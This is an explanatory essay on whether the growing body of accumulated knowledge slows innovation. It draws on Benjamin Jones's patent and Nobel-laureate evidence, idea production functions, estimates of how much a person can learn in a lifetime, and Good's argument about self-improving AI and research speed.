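# How much one lifetime of learning allows, and whether accumulated knowledge limits the pace of innovation

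## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human knowledge grows from one generation to the next, but each person starts life knowing almost nothing, learns at a limited rate and dies. The next person starts over with more to learn. Economists and cultural evolution researchers have long asked whether this slows innovation as knowledge accumulates. The question also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters expect machines that do research to improve far faster than people ever have, while others expect the amount of accumulated knowledge to slow machines too.

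An American research mathematician, for example, has typically spent thirteen years at school, four at college and about six in graduate school. Among men who received a US doctorate in mathematics or statistics in 2023, the median age at the doctorate was 29.2, according to *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex*, a table from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES). Retirement at 65 leaves about 36 years to work. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) describes research in which scientists' work became less disruptive as they aged, so the later years may contribute less to innovation.

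In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten top-ranking journals over 64 years. The average age at a first paper there rose significantly, as did the number of coauthors per article and the number of references in single-author articles. Age at first publication is an indirect measure of how much there is to learn, since it would also rise if journals became more selective or took longer to publish. The larger teams and longer reference lists are also consistent with there being more to learn.

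### Cumulative culture and the burden of knowledge

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what any individual could have invented alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain why humans have so much richer repertoires than other animals. Cumulative culture requires some people to improve on what they received and others to copy the improvements well enough for them to survive. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

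A population can lose accumulated skills when it becomes too small or isolated, or when learners lose touch with experts. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the people of Tasmania lost some of their complex tools because of demographic change. To keep knowledge, each generation has to learn what earlier ones knew, and the time, effort and copying error this involves are called the acquisition cost. Copying the most successful people lowers this cost somewhat, because a group can keep and even refine a technique that none of its members understands.

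Scholars still disagree about what makes a culture cumulative. The usual criterion is that improvements accumulate across generations, but some recent work puts more weight on open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and more varied things. On either view, each generation has to spend time and effort learning what earlier generations already knew.

To add to a field, a person must first reach its knowledge frontier, the limit of what is known. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, called the growing amount an innovator must learn to get there the "burden of knowledge". He starts from the observation that people can inherit wealth such as a house, but must acquire knowledge through their own education. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones replies that one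 must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows.

In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), the economist Charles Jones distinguishes ideas from the people who understand them, and the distinction explains why this matters for growth. An idea is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else's. Ten factories can build the same computer chip from one design. A scientist who understands the design is rival, because she can't work on two projects at once. Training another person to understand the design takes years, even though copying it costs almost nothing.

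Innovators can respond to a growing burden by studying for longer. Someone who finishes training at 29 instead of 25, and retires at 65, loses a tenth of a forty-year career. Innovators can also reduce their breadth of expertise, the share of a field's underlying knowledge that one person masters, but then they need colleagues. Benjamin Jones illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so he had to join them. One anecdote cannot show that such dependence has become more common, so Jones tested the idea on patent records.

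### Research productivity and the idea production function

If innovators do face a growing burden, each of them should achieve less, other things equal. Economists measure this with research productivity, which is progress divided by the number of researchers producing it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) rearranges this relation, so that economic growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35 percent a year. By 2017 the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since growth had stayed the same, research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

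The burden of knowledge is one possible reason for such a fall. Another is fishing out, the hypothesis that ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first, no matter how well trained they are. Charles Jones compares it to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Old discoveries also help people make new ones, as calculus helped physics, and this counteracts both effects.

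Economists summarise the balance of these effects in an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of progress from research inputs and the knowledge already held. In its simplest form it reads:

**new knowledge per year = ν × number of researchers × (existing knowledge)^φ**

The constant ν (nu) only sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) is the knowledge feedback. Existing knowledge makes each researcher more effective when φ is positive, has no effect when φ is zero, and makes further advances harder when φ is negative.

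Suppose a field holds 100 units of knowledge and its 100 researchers add 2 units a year, a growth rate of 2 percent. The stock then grows to 400 units while the number of researchers stays the same. If φ is 0.5, the fourfold stock doubles the yearly addition (4^0.5 = 2) to 4 units. If φ is 0, the addition stays at 2 units. If φ is −0.5, it halves to 1 unit. The table also includes φ = 1.

| φ | Units added per year at a stock of 400 | Growth rate at that point | Researchers needed to restore 2% growth | Years for 100 researchers to go from 100 to 400 units |
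|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2% | 100 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1% | 200 | 100 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5% | 400 | 150 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.25% | 800 | 233 |

In the row for φ = 0.5, each researcher finds twice as much new knowledge as before, because earlier discoveries help. Yet the growth rate has halved, and so has research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it, because they measure progress in percentages. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In this simple formula, a fall in research productivity shows that φ is below 1, but not that φ is negative or that an hour of research now turns up less than it used to.

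Early models of growth through ideas, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, in effect assumed φ = 1, so a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant growth rate forever. If φ is below 1, sustaining a constant growth rate requires a growing number of researchers. The growth rate of knowledge equals ν times the number of researchers divided by (existing knowledge)^(1−φ), which stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, knowledge must therefore grow at n/(1−φ) in the long run. With 1 percent more researchers every year, that is 2 percent for φ = 0.5, 1 percent for φ = 0 and about 0.67 percent for φ = −0.5. Charles Jones also gives a version of the formula that allows for duplicated work, in which twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas.

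In Benjamin Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as fishing out does in the standard models, where new ideas get harder to find because the easier ones have been taken. He leaves open whether the burden produces the appearance of fishing out or slows growth further on top of it. When all researchers are human, both readings can imply the same growth rate, so a forecaster cannot tell from that number alone which is right. The two readings could imply different growth rates for machines, because a machine that could copy everything its predecessor had learned would avoid most of the work of learning it, but any fishing out would still slow it down.

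### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The case for very fast machine progress goes back to a three-step argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
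3. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the repetition produces an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and he expected it by 2000. He was describing what is now called a self-improving machine, an AI system that does the research that makes it or its successor more capable.

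The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in premises and found that it depends mostly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. But returns might diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and a 2.5 percent gain in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above the start. He points out that the thesis only has to hold long enough to reach superintelligence, so Good's conclusion would still hold if the limit were far above the human level.

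A limit on learning could make the argument fail at its second step. Design depends on what earlier engineers learned as well as on cleverness. A machine cleverer than any engineer still couldn't design chips if it knew nothing about making them. Chalmers allows for something close to this when he notes that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. How much the limit matters depends on how easily the machine can absorb existing knowledge.

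Learning could also slow the third step if every new generation had to study before it could contribute. Chalmers quotes an early sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time. Because the designers run on the faster computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If each generation also needed one calendar year of learning, the first ten would take about 14 years instead of just under four, and there could never be more than one generation a year, however fast the designers thought.

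Writers such as Hall, Levy and Chollet, who credit accumulated culture more than individual intelligence, doubt that machines can escape such limits. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive.

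### The questions a forecaster has to answer

Whether a forecast of fast machine progress is credible depends on a chain of questions, in which each answer feeds into the next.

1. **How much can one person learn in a lifetime?** A ceiling on learning matters only if it is low compared with what a field requires.
2. **Do innovators have more to learn than their predecessors did?** A growing stock of knowledge does not settle this, because better textbooks shorten the climb and some old knowledge stops being needed.
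3. **Does the extra learning slow innovation, or could it stop it?** In the simple formula progress never halts at any value of φ, but that formula leaves out the length of a life.
4. **Why does research yield less per researcher?** The burden of knowledge and fishing out can leave the same mark on growth figures, and telling them apart takes other evidence.
5. **Does culture or individual intelligence set the pace?** If culture does most of the work, a single very intelligent machine may add less than Good supposed.
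6. **Which human limits apply to machines?** Lifespan, reading speed and the need to train every newcomer from nothing are facts about people, and each needs checking separately.
7. **How much faster could research go?** Even if machines take over most of the work, the tasks they do badly or cannot hurry may hold back the rest.
8. **Would self-improvement speed up or fade?** With hardware fixed, this turns on whether doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the AI systems.

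## Estimating how much one person can learn in a lifetime

How much a person can learn in a lifetime depends on how fast they take in information, how much their brain can store and how many years they have to learn. Researchers have measured each separately. Their results range from about a billion bits to hundreds of trillions, mostly because they measured different things. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight bits make a byte, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

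### The rate of intake

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveyed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second. By comparison, the download rate of a typical American home is about 262 million bits a second (New York Times, 2024).

To get a rate, Zheng and Meister take a task with a clear standard of success and measure how much uncertainty a person resolves each second, counting only the differences between actions that matter to the task. When a typist copies a manuscript, for example, they ignore how hard the typist strikes each key, because it makes no difference to the copy. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. If the typist chose at random among 32 keys, each keystroke would carry five bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only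 about one, which gives 10 bits a second. Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random characters, which shows that they rely on this predictability.

Slow fingers could explain the typist's result, so they also looked at contests that separate looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 of them after five minutes' study, or 4.9 bits a second. A champion at memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards managed 17.7 bits a second. Most people would be slower than these record holders and champions.

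Other tasks give higher rates. Zheng and Meister list 39 bits a second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They expect the true rate for speech to be lower, because the 39 bits include much of the redundancy in language. Their reading figure also looks high. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is about 20 bits a second. A scholar might therefore take in information at twice the headline rate, which is a small error for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

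The most obvious objection to the low figure is that people seem to see far more than 10 bits' worth of detail at every glance, and the eye's six million cone cells can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister reply that the impression of seeing everything sharply is an illusion, because vision is poor away from the centre of gaze and people retain little of what they don't attend to. They also doubt that anyone has a photographic memory, since such a person would easily win the memory contests. One artist is famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have learned only about 4 bits a second.

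Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning might bypass the limit, though they have seen no convincing account of how. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adjusted to seeing edges within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180. Learning that restriction perfectly takes only about two bits (the base-2 logarithm of 180/40). This example shows that one kind of unconscious learning can require very little information, but it doesn't show how much people absorb when they acquire an accent or learn to ride a bicycle.

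*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) interprets the 10 bits more narrowly, as the speed at which people choose between outcomes that matter to a task. On this account, much of the complexity of behaviour can come from the body's structure, lower-level nervous control and sensory feedback. For example, a waiter crossing a crowded room makes a few choices about his route while his muscles make constant small corrections to keep the tray level. A rate that counts only these choices misses most of what he learned in order to carry the tray. The omission matters more for surgeons and glassblowers than for mathematicians, who acquire most of their knowledge through language and symbols.

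### How much people retain

The typist can forget each sentence after copying it, so we can't infer how much a person keeps from the rate of intake. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much information from experience a normal adult remembers. He used several methods, based on how fast people take information into long-term memory, how fast they lose it, and how much they must have stored to perform as they do.

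*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer estimated intake. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, in which even a vague memory would help. Often a second group took the same test without having studied the material, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided it by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

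Another of Landauer's methods used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each word. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that all his estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks the result is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also leaves out physical skills such as cycling. After Hunter published a critique in 1988, Landauer replied, in the title of his response, that he had estimated what people remember, not their underlying capacities. A billion bits is therefore an estimate of what people remember from ordinary life, and someone who studied harder might retain more.

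Experiments with pictures show how much people can add to their memory in a single day. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. The participants didn't know which details they would need to remember. They then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92 percent of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object, 88 percent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87 percent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

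To convert these scores into bits, Brady and colleagues extended a model of Landauer's that gives each picture a random code. Mistakes happen when two pictures share a code, so higher accuracy requires longer codes. They estimated that each picture required 13.8 bits to recognise the kind of object, 2 more for the particular example and another 2 for its state, a total of 17.8. That comes to about 44,500 bits for 2,500 pictures, or roughly 6 bits for each second of viewing, which is three times Landauer's usual rate but below 10 bits per second. The model doesn't measure the detail in a memory. It would give the same code length for coloured letters as for landscapes if people recognised both equally well, and Brady and colleagues say it doesn't reveal the true capacity of visual memory.

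Picture memory also depends on what people already know. Konkle, Brady and colleagues, in *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, showed people 2,800 pictures, and accuracy was still 82 percent when a category contained 16 examples. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes research by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski linking this large capacity to meaning. Someone who knows what boats are can remember a particular boat more easily than a meaningless shape, so earlier learning makes later learning easier.

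Mollica and Piantadosi tried to count the information in an adult's knowledge of English, a large body of lasting knowledge. For each part of the language, they estimated how many possibilities a child faces before learning and how many remain afterwards. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, almost all of it for word meanings. They assume 40,000 words and idioms, each with a meaning described by 300 dimensions at one bit per dimension, which gives 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, and knowing which words are common adds 80,000. Grammar adds only about 700, the information needed to parse 111 varied textbook sentences that cover most of its structures.

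The estimate for meanings is the weakest part, because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning contains. Under other assumptions the total ranges from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, and it leaves out tone of voice, conversational conventions and much else. Even the highest total is about 4 percent of Landauer's billion bits. A lifetime's memory could apparently hold many bodies of knowledge the size of a language, if a person had time to learn them.

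### The size of the store

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories by changing the strength of synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal one another. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have, using electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, from three adult rats.

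Sometimes one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both have received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs, using size as a stand-in for strength. Synapses within a pair typically varied in size by only about 8 percent, while synapses as a whole varied by a factor of 60. That range has room for 26 sizes that could be told apart fairly reliably, each about 17 percent larger than the one before. Identifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits of information.

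Zheng and Meister round this to 5 bits and multiply by the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human brain. The result is 500 trillion bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round down to 50. They apply a measurement from a few rat synapses to the whole human brain and assume that every combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain. In *The Computer and the Brain*, the mathematician John von Neumann gives a far higher figure, 10^20 bits, but he was counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime.

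*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach a bound based on counting their possible states. A real network has to retrieve the information through the firing of its cells. Synapses also may not be the only place memories are stored. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) lists reasons for doubt, including that most of the spines on which hippocampal synapses sit are replaced every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. Cook's suggestion that the machinery which reads genes also stores memories is speculative.

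None of these uncertainties is large enough to make storage the limit. Even if the brain could use only a thousandth of the 60 terabytes, it would have nearly 500 times the space that Landauer's billion bits need. Zheng and Meister suggest that the surplus leaves room for inefficient ways of storing information. Landauer speculated that it helps people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. The surplus also means that old people don't run out of room to learn more.

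### The years available

Expertise takes many years to acquire, and the standard estimate comes from chess. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so it came from recognising familiar groups of pieces and recalling each group as a unit, not simply from a better memory.

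Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that stored such groups of chess pieces, and estimated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them to match a master's recall. An educated adult knows about as many words. Simon and Chase also observed that almost nobody had become a grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense involvement in the game. That figure is based on successful players who had the training of their day, many of whom began as children with school to attend. Better teaching might shorten the time.

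The amount of information involved can't explain why mastery takes so long. Suppose that a master knows 50,000 patterns and that each takes 300 bits, as Mollica and Piantadosi assume for the meaning of a word. At Landauer's two bits a second, a player could store all 15 million bits in about 2,100 hours, or less than a year and a half at four hours a day. Ten years at the same pace is 14,600 hours. The 300 bits are only an illustration, but the gap is large enough to suggest that players spend most of their time learning which patterns matter and practising their use.

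Learning three more fields at ten years each would take up 30 of the roughly 36 working years that a mathematician has left after the doctorate. Neighbouring fields share some groundwork, so learning them often takes less time, but nobody can master more than a handful of distant fields and still have time to contribute to them.

### Two lifetime sums

A person's rate of intake and lifespan limit how much they can take in. At 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person takes in 576,000 bits a day, or about 17 billion bits (2.1 gigabytes) over 80 years. Zheng and Meister generously assume 100 years without sleep and get just under 4 gigabytes. The table compares the results.

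| Estimate | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 1.6 megabytes |
| Knowledge an adult retains (Landauer) | about 1 billion | 125 megabytes |
| 2 bits a second, 16 hours a day, 80 years | 3.4 billion | 420 megabytes |
| 10 bits a second, 16 hours a day, 80 years | 17 billion | 2.1 gigabytes |
| Upper bound from synapses (Zheng and Meister) | 500 trillion | about 60 terabytes |

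The 17 billion bits are about 17 times Landauer's figure. Most of the gap arises because people use information without keeping it, as the typist does. Counting only the two bits a second that people still remember when tested, instead of the 10 they handle, reduces the total to 3.4 billion. That is still about three times Landauer's figure, but the difference is within the error that Merkle allows. The total would also be lower if it accounted for forgetting over the following years, since the tests came only minutes to days after learning, and for the large share of waking time that people spend on things they already know.

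Counting scientific papers makes the estimate easier to relate to research. Someone who read ten papers every day for forty years would read 146,000. At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, a 5,000-word paper takes 21 minutes, so ten would take three and a half hours a day. The US National Science Foundation counted about 3.3 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2022. At that rate, the world publishes 146,000 articles in about 16 days.

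Readers also remember only part of a paper. At one bit per character, a 5,000-word paper holds about 25,000 bits. A reader who retains two bits a second remembers about a tenth of that, and less over the years.

This comparison overstates the problem for any one researcher, because almost nobody needs the whole of science. A specialist whose field produces 2,000 papers a year could read them all at five or six a day. But specialists have to be narrow, because even reading ten papers a day would cover about a tenth of one percent of the scientific papers published each year.

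### What a count of bits leaves out

Bits measure how many possibilities a piece of information rules out, which has little to do with how useful it is. The champion who memorised 1,467 random digits in five minutes took in twice as many bits as Mollica and Piantadosi assign to all of English grammar. The digits have no use after the contest, but grammar lets a person understand sentences that nobody has spoken before. Grammar also takes children years to learn, because they have to infer the rules from examples. Two fields that contain the same number of bits could therefore take very different amounts of time to learn.

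Better organisation of knowledge can reduce how much a person needs to learn. A student who knows Kepler's third law can work out from a planet's distance to the sun how long its orbit takes, instead of memorising a table. A theory that replaces many separate facts adds to knowledge while leaving the next generation less to learn. Nobody can tell how often this happens from the number of published papers, because one textbook chapter may replace hundreds of them and many others repeat one another.

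Writing lets people use far more knowledge than they can remember. A chemist who needs a boiling point can look it up, and has to remember only that such tables exist and how to read them. Reference works are less help with the understanding needed to notice that a result is odd or that two problems are alike, because nobody can look up a connection without first suspecting it. Researchers also have to read whatever they look up, at about 20 bits a second.

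A forecaster can therefore treat time as the main limit on how much a person can learn and largely ignore the brain's storage capacity. These calculations can't show how much learning time a field requires, or whether that amount is growing. To find out, economists study how innovators spend their lives, including the age at which they first invent something.

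## Testing whether innovators have more to learn than they used to

No record directly shows how much an innovator had to learn before inventing something, so Benjamin Jones looked for indirect evidence in US patents. If inventors have more to learn than they used to, they should start later, work in narrower fields and need more colleagues. He used records of 2.9 million patents from 1963 to 1999. For the 2.1 million from 1975 onwards, the records also list the earlier patents that each one cites and the names of its inventors, which let him follow people from one invention to the next.

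### Six facts about inventors

Teamwork is the easiest of these to measure, because every patent names its inventors. The average rose from 1.73 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, an increase of 35 percent. Jones found a rise in all 36 technological categories he examined and for every type of patent owner, so a shift towards fields that have always used large teams can't fully explain the trend. But teams could also have grown because communication became cheaper or equipment more expensive, so larger teams alone are weak evidence of a growing burden of knowledge.

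Jones used age at first invention as a proxy for the length of training. Patents don't give ages, so he looked up inventors by name and zip code on a website that held birth dates from US public records. Of the 224,152 inventors with a zip code, he found a unique match for 56,281. Some of them had probably invented things before the detailed records began in 1975, so he measured the trend using only people who first appeared in 1985 or later, at ages 25 to 35. The average age at first invention among these 6,541 inventors rose by 0.66 years per decade, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 0.8. The age limits probably make the trend look smaller than it was, because they exclude anyone who started after 35. The rise doesn't seem to be due to inventions taking longer, because the gaps between an inventor's successive patents were short and didn't lengthen.

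The 56,281 inventors make up 7.5 percent of US inventors and are not a random sample. Zip codes appear only on patents whose inventors had not yet signed over the rights, usually to an employer, so the sample favours people who had worked independently at some point. Jones found that these inventors signed over their other patents to corporations about as often as the average US inventor, and that adjusting for ownership and team size barely changed the age trend. A sample of unusually young or old inventors would give the wrong average age, but it would not create a trend unless it became steadily less representative from year to year.

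To measure specialisation, Jones calculated how often an inventor's next patent fell into a different one of the patent office's 414 classes. He counted only people who invented alone, because a narrow expert can appear to change fields by joining a team that already has the missing expertise. He also counted only successive patents applied for within three years of each other, because inventors near the end of the records would otherwise have looked more specialised, having had less time to switch. About 54 percent of these successive patents changed class, and the share fell by around 6 percent per decade. Many moves between 414 classes must be small, but the decline was about the same when Jones used 36 categories or only six.

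Besides these three trends over time, Jones also compared fields with one another, using the patents behind each invention to measure how much knowledge it rests on. A patent cites earlier patents, which cite earlier ones, and the whole set forms a citation tree. He compared trees only within the same year, because later patents have more predecessors in the records.

Patents with larger trees had larger teams. A patent whose tree was one standard deviation larger than average had about 0.15 more inventors, and the increase was steeper among the largest trees. The relationship became slightly stronger when Jones adjusted for the number of direct citations, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because larger teams cite more. Lone inventors whose patents had larger trees were also less likely to change fields, though only by one or two percentage points.

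The sixth fact, which surprised him, is that inventors in very different fields produce their first patent at almost the same age, as these examples from his data show.

| Field | Average age at first invention | Inventors per patent | Lone inventors' successive patents that change field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 29.9 | 2.91 | 25% |
| Organic compounds | 29.4 | 2.57 | 32% |
| Semiconductor devices | 29.3 | 2.25 | 34% |
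| Amusement devices | 29.5 | 1.41 | 37% |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 29.1 | 1.42 | 50% |

The ages in the table are for people who first patented between 23 and 33. That narrow range would hide some of the difference between fields, but Jones found the same pattern with other ranges. Even within a single year's patents, a tree one standard deviation larger went with a delay of at most 0.1 years. (The last column is only a rough guide, because some categories are broader than others and so harder to leave.)

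### Why inventors in difficult fields don't start later

If age at first invention measures how much people have to learn, drug inventors should be years older than furniture designers when they first invent something. If they aren't, a sceptic could conclude that it measures something else, such as the age at which people finish university.

Jones's explanation is that people choose both their field and how much of it to learn. If drug research demanded ten extra years of study for the same income, few people would enter it. Those who do enter learn a narrower part of the field in about the usual time, and find colleagues who know the rest. The extra difficulty therefore affects specialisation and team size but has little effect on age. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, expresses the relation as a formula:

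**training time = breadth of expertise × distance to the knowledge frontier**

Suppose one field would take 20 years to learn in full and another would take 40. Someone who trains for ten years masters half of the first field or a quarter of the second. People in both fields start work at the same age, but covering the second field takes at least four people instead of two.

The formula also explains why Jones emphasizes the combination of trends. Suppose one generation trains for 10 years and masters half its field, while a later one trains for 12 years and masters 40 percent. The distance to the frontier has then grown from 20 years of study to 30. Patent records show inventors both starting later and changing fields less often, which is hard to explain if the distance had stayed the same. Longer training alone could mean that people were choosing to learn more broadly.

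The formula's weakness is that it measures distance to the frontier in years of study. If universities taught less efficiently or demanded more qualifications, the frontier would seem further away even if there were no more to learn. Extra qualifications alone wouldn't make people narrower, but they could if employers and grant committees also came to favour narrow specialists. Critics who blame the decay of academic institutions have such changes in mind. Jones's results count somewhat against them, because he found all three trends among corporate and independent inventors as well as in research institutions. However, many corporate inventors attended the same universities, so patent data alone can't show which explanation is right.

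### The age of great achievements

The detailed patent records cover only 25 years, so Jones looked further back using two lists of great innovators: Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. He dated each achievement by when the person did the work, not when the prize came. Only 7 percent of the people appear on both lists, yet the ages at achievement are very similar. About 42 percent of the achievements came when the innovator was in their thirties and 30 percent in their forties. Only 7 percent came by age 26, when Einstein and Dirac produced major work.

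Over the twentieth century, the average age at a great achievement rose by five or six years, or by about eight after Jones adjusted for field and country of birth. Part of this rise occurred because the whole population grew older. If there are more 50-year-old scientists, more discoveries will come from 50-year-olds, even if people do their best work at the same age as before. Jones used US census data to separate out this effect for American innovators. The ageing population accounted for about three of the eight years. The other five came from a rise in the age at which people were most likely to do great work.

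Nearly all of that change came at the start of careers. Jones estimates that great innovators typically began active research at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) redrew Jones's curves from his equations and put the most productive age at about 32 in 1900 and 38 in 2000. Innovators didn't make up for the late start by achieving more in later life, and Jones estimates that a person's lifetime potential for great work fell by about 30 percent as a result.

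Nobel laureates also spent longer in education, and the age at which they received their highest degree rose by about four years over the twentieth century. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), most laureates early in the century had their doctorates by 25, but by the end of the century almost none in physics or chemistry did.

Jones used the two world wars to test whether training controls when people do great work. He compared future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war broke out, in 1914 or 1939, with those who reached that stage in other years. Both wars delayed the doctorate by about two years. But people might have gone back to finish either because they needed the knowledge or because they needed the degree, so the timing of their later research is better evidence. Those interrupted by the Second World War made their great discoveries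 two to three years later than otherwise expected, though Jones found little such delay after the First. People who were 20 to 25 during either war were also much less likely to produce great work between 25 and 30, after the war had ended, apparently because they still had to make up the training they had missed.

Jones considers several other reasons for longer training:

- **Longer lives.** People who expect a longer career have more reason to invest in education. But an American who reached the age of ten in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few innovators of any period did great work after that age.
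- **Funding.** Scientists who depend on large grants may need a longer apprenticeship to build a reputation. Economists rarely need large grants, yet economics laureates also came to do their best work later.
- **Prize committees.** The Nobel committees may have come to prefer older scientists. The inventors in the almanacs show much the same trend, and no committee chose them.

His reply about grants does not rule out a role for other kinds of credentials, because economics departments can lengthen a doctorate for reasons unrelated to equipment or to how much there is to learn.

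### Whether new knowledge replaces the old

A more basic objection is that the amount to learn need not grow as knowledge accumulates, because new discoveries often replace old ones. Medieval astronomers who used Ptolemy's earth-centred model had to master a system of circles upon circles. Once astronomers had put the sun at the centre and replaced the circles with ellipses, their students could skip most of that work. People can also use knowledge without acquiring it, as when a software entrepreneur buys a laptop without knowing how to design its chips.

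Defenders of the burden of knowledge hypothesis reply that such clean replacements are unusual. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics because it remains an excellent approximation at everyday speeds. And a person who overturns a theory usually has to master it first, even if their students don't.

Mathematics retains more of its old knowledge than most subjects. Mesoudi plotted the age at which British students learn each mathematical topic against the date of its discovery. Students aged five to seven learn basic arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars developed around 2000 BC. Those aged 11 to 14 learn algebra, which medieval Arab scholars did most to develop, and those aged 16 to 18 learn calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century. Students meet measure theory, which dates from around 1900, at master's level, when they are at least 22. A smooth curve fits the points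 almost perfectly (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit), but a curve would fit well for any list in which dates and ages both rise steadily.

The chart supports both sides of the argument. Students can't skip arithmetic on the way to calculus, and by master's level they have learned nothing discovered after about 1900, so another century of mathematics lies ahead. But they cover some 3,700 years of discoveries, from arithmetic to calculus, in about a dozen years of school. Teachers have found much shorter routes than the discoverers took, and have dropped some things, such as the Babylonians' base-60 numbers. Mesoudi's chart also describes only today's curriculum, and showing that the load has grown would require a comparison with older ones. Brendel and Schweitzer offer better evidence on whether it has grown, having found a rise in the age at which mathematicians first publish in leading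 journals.

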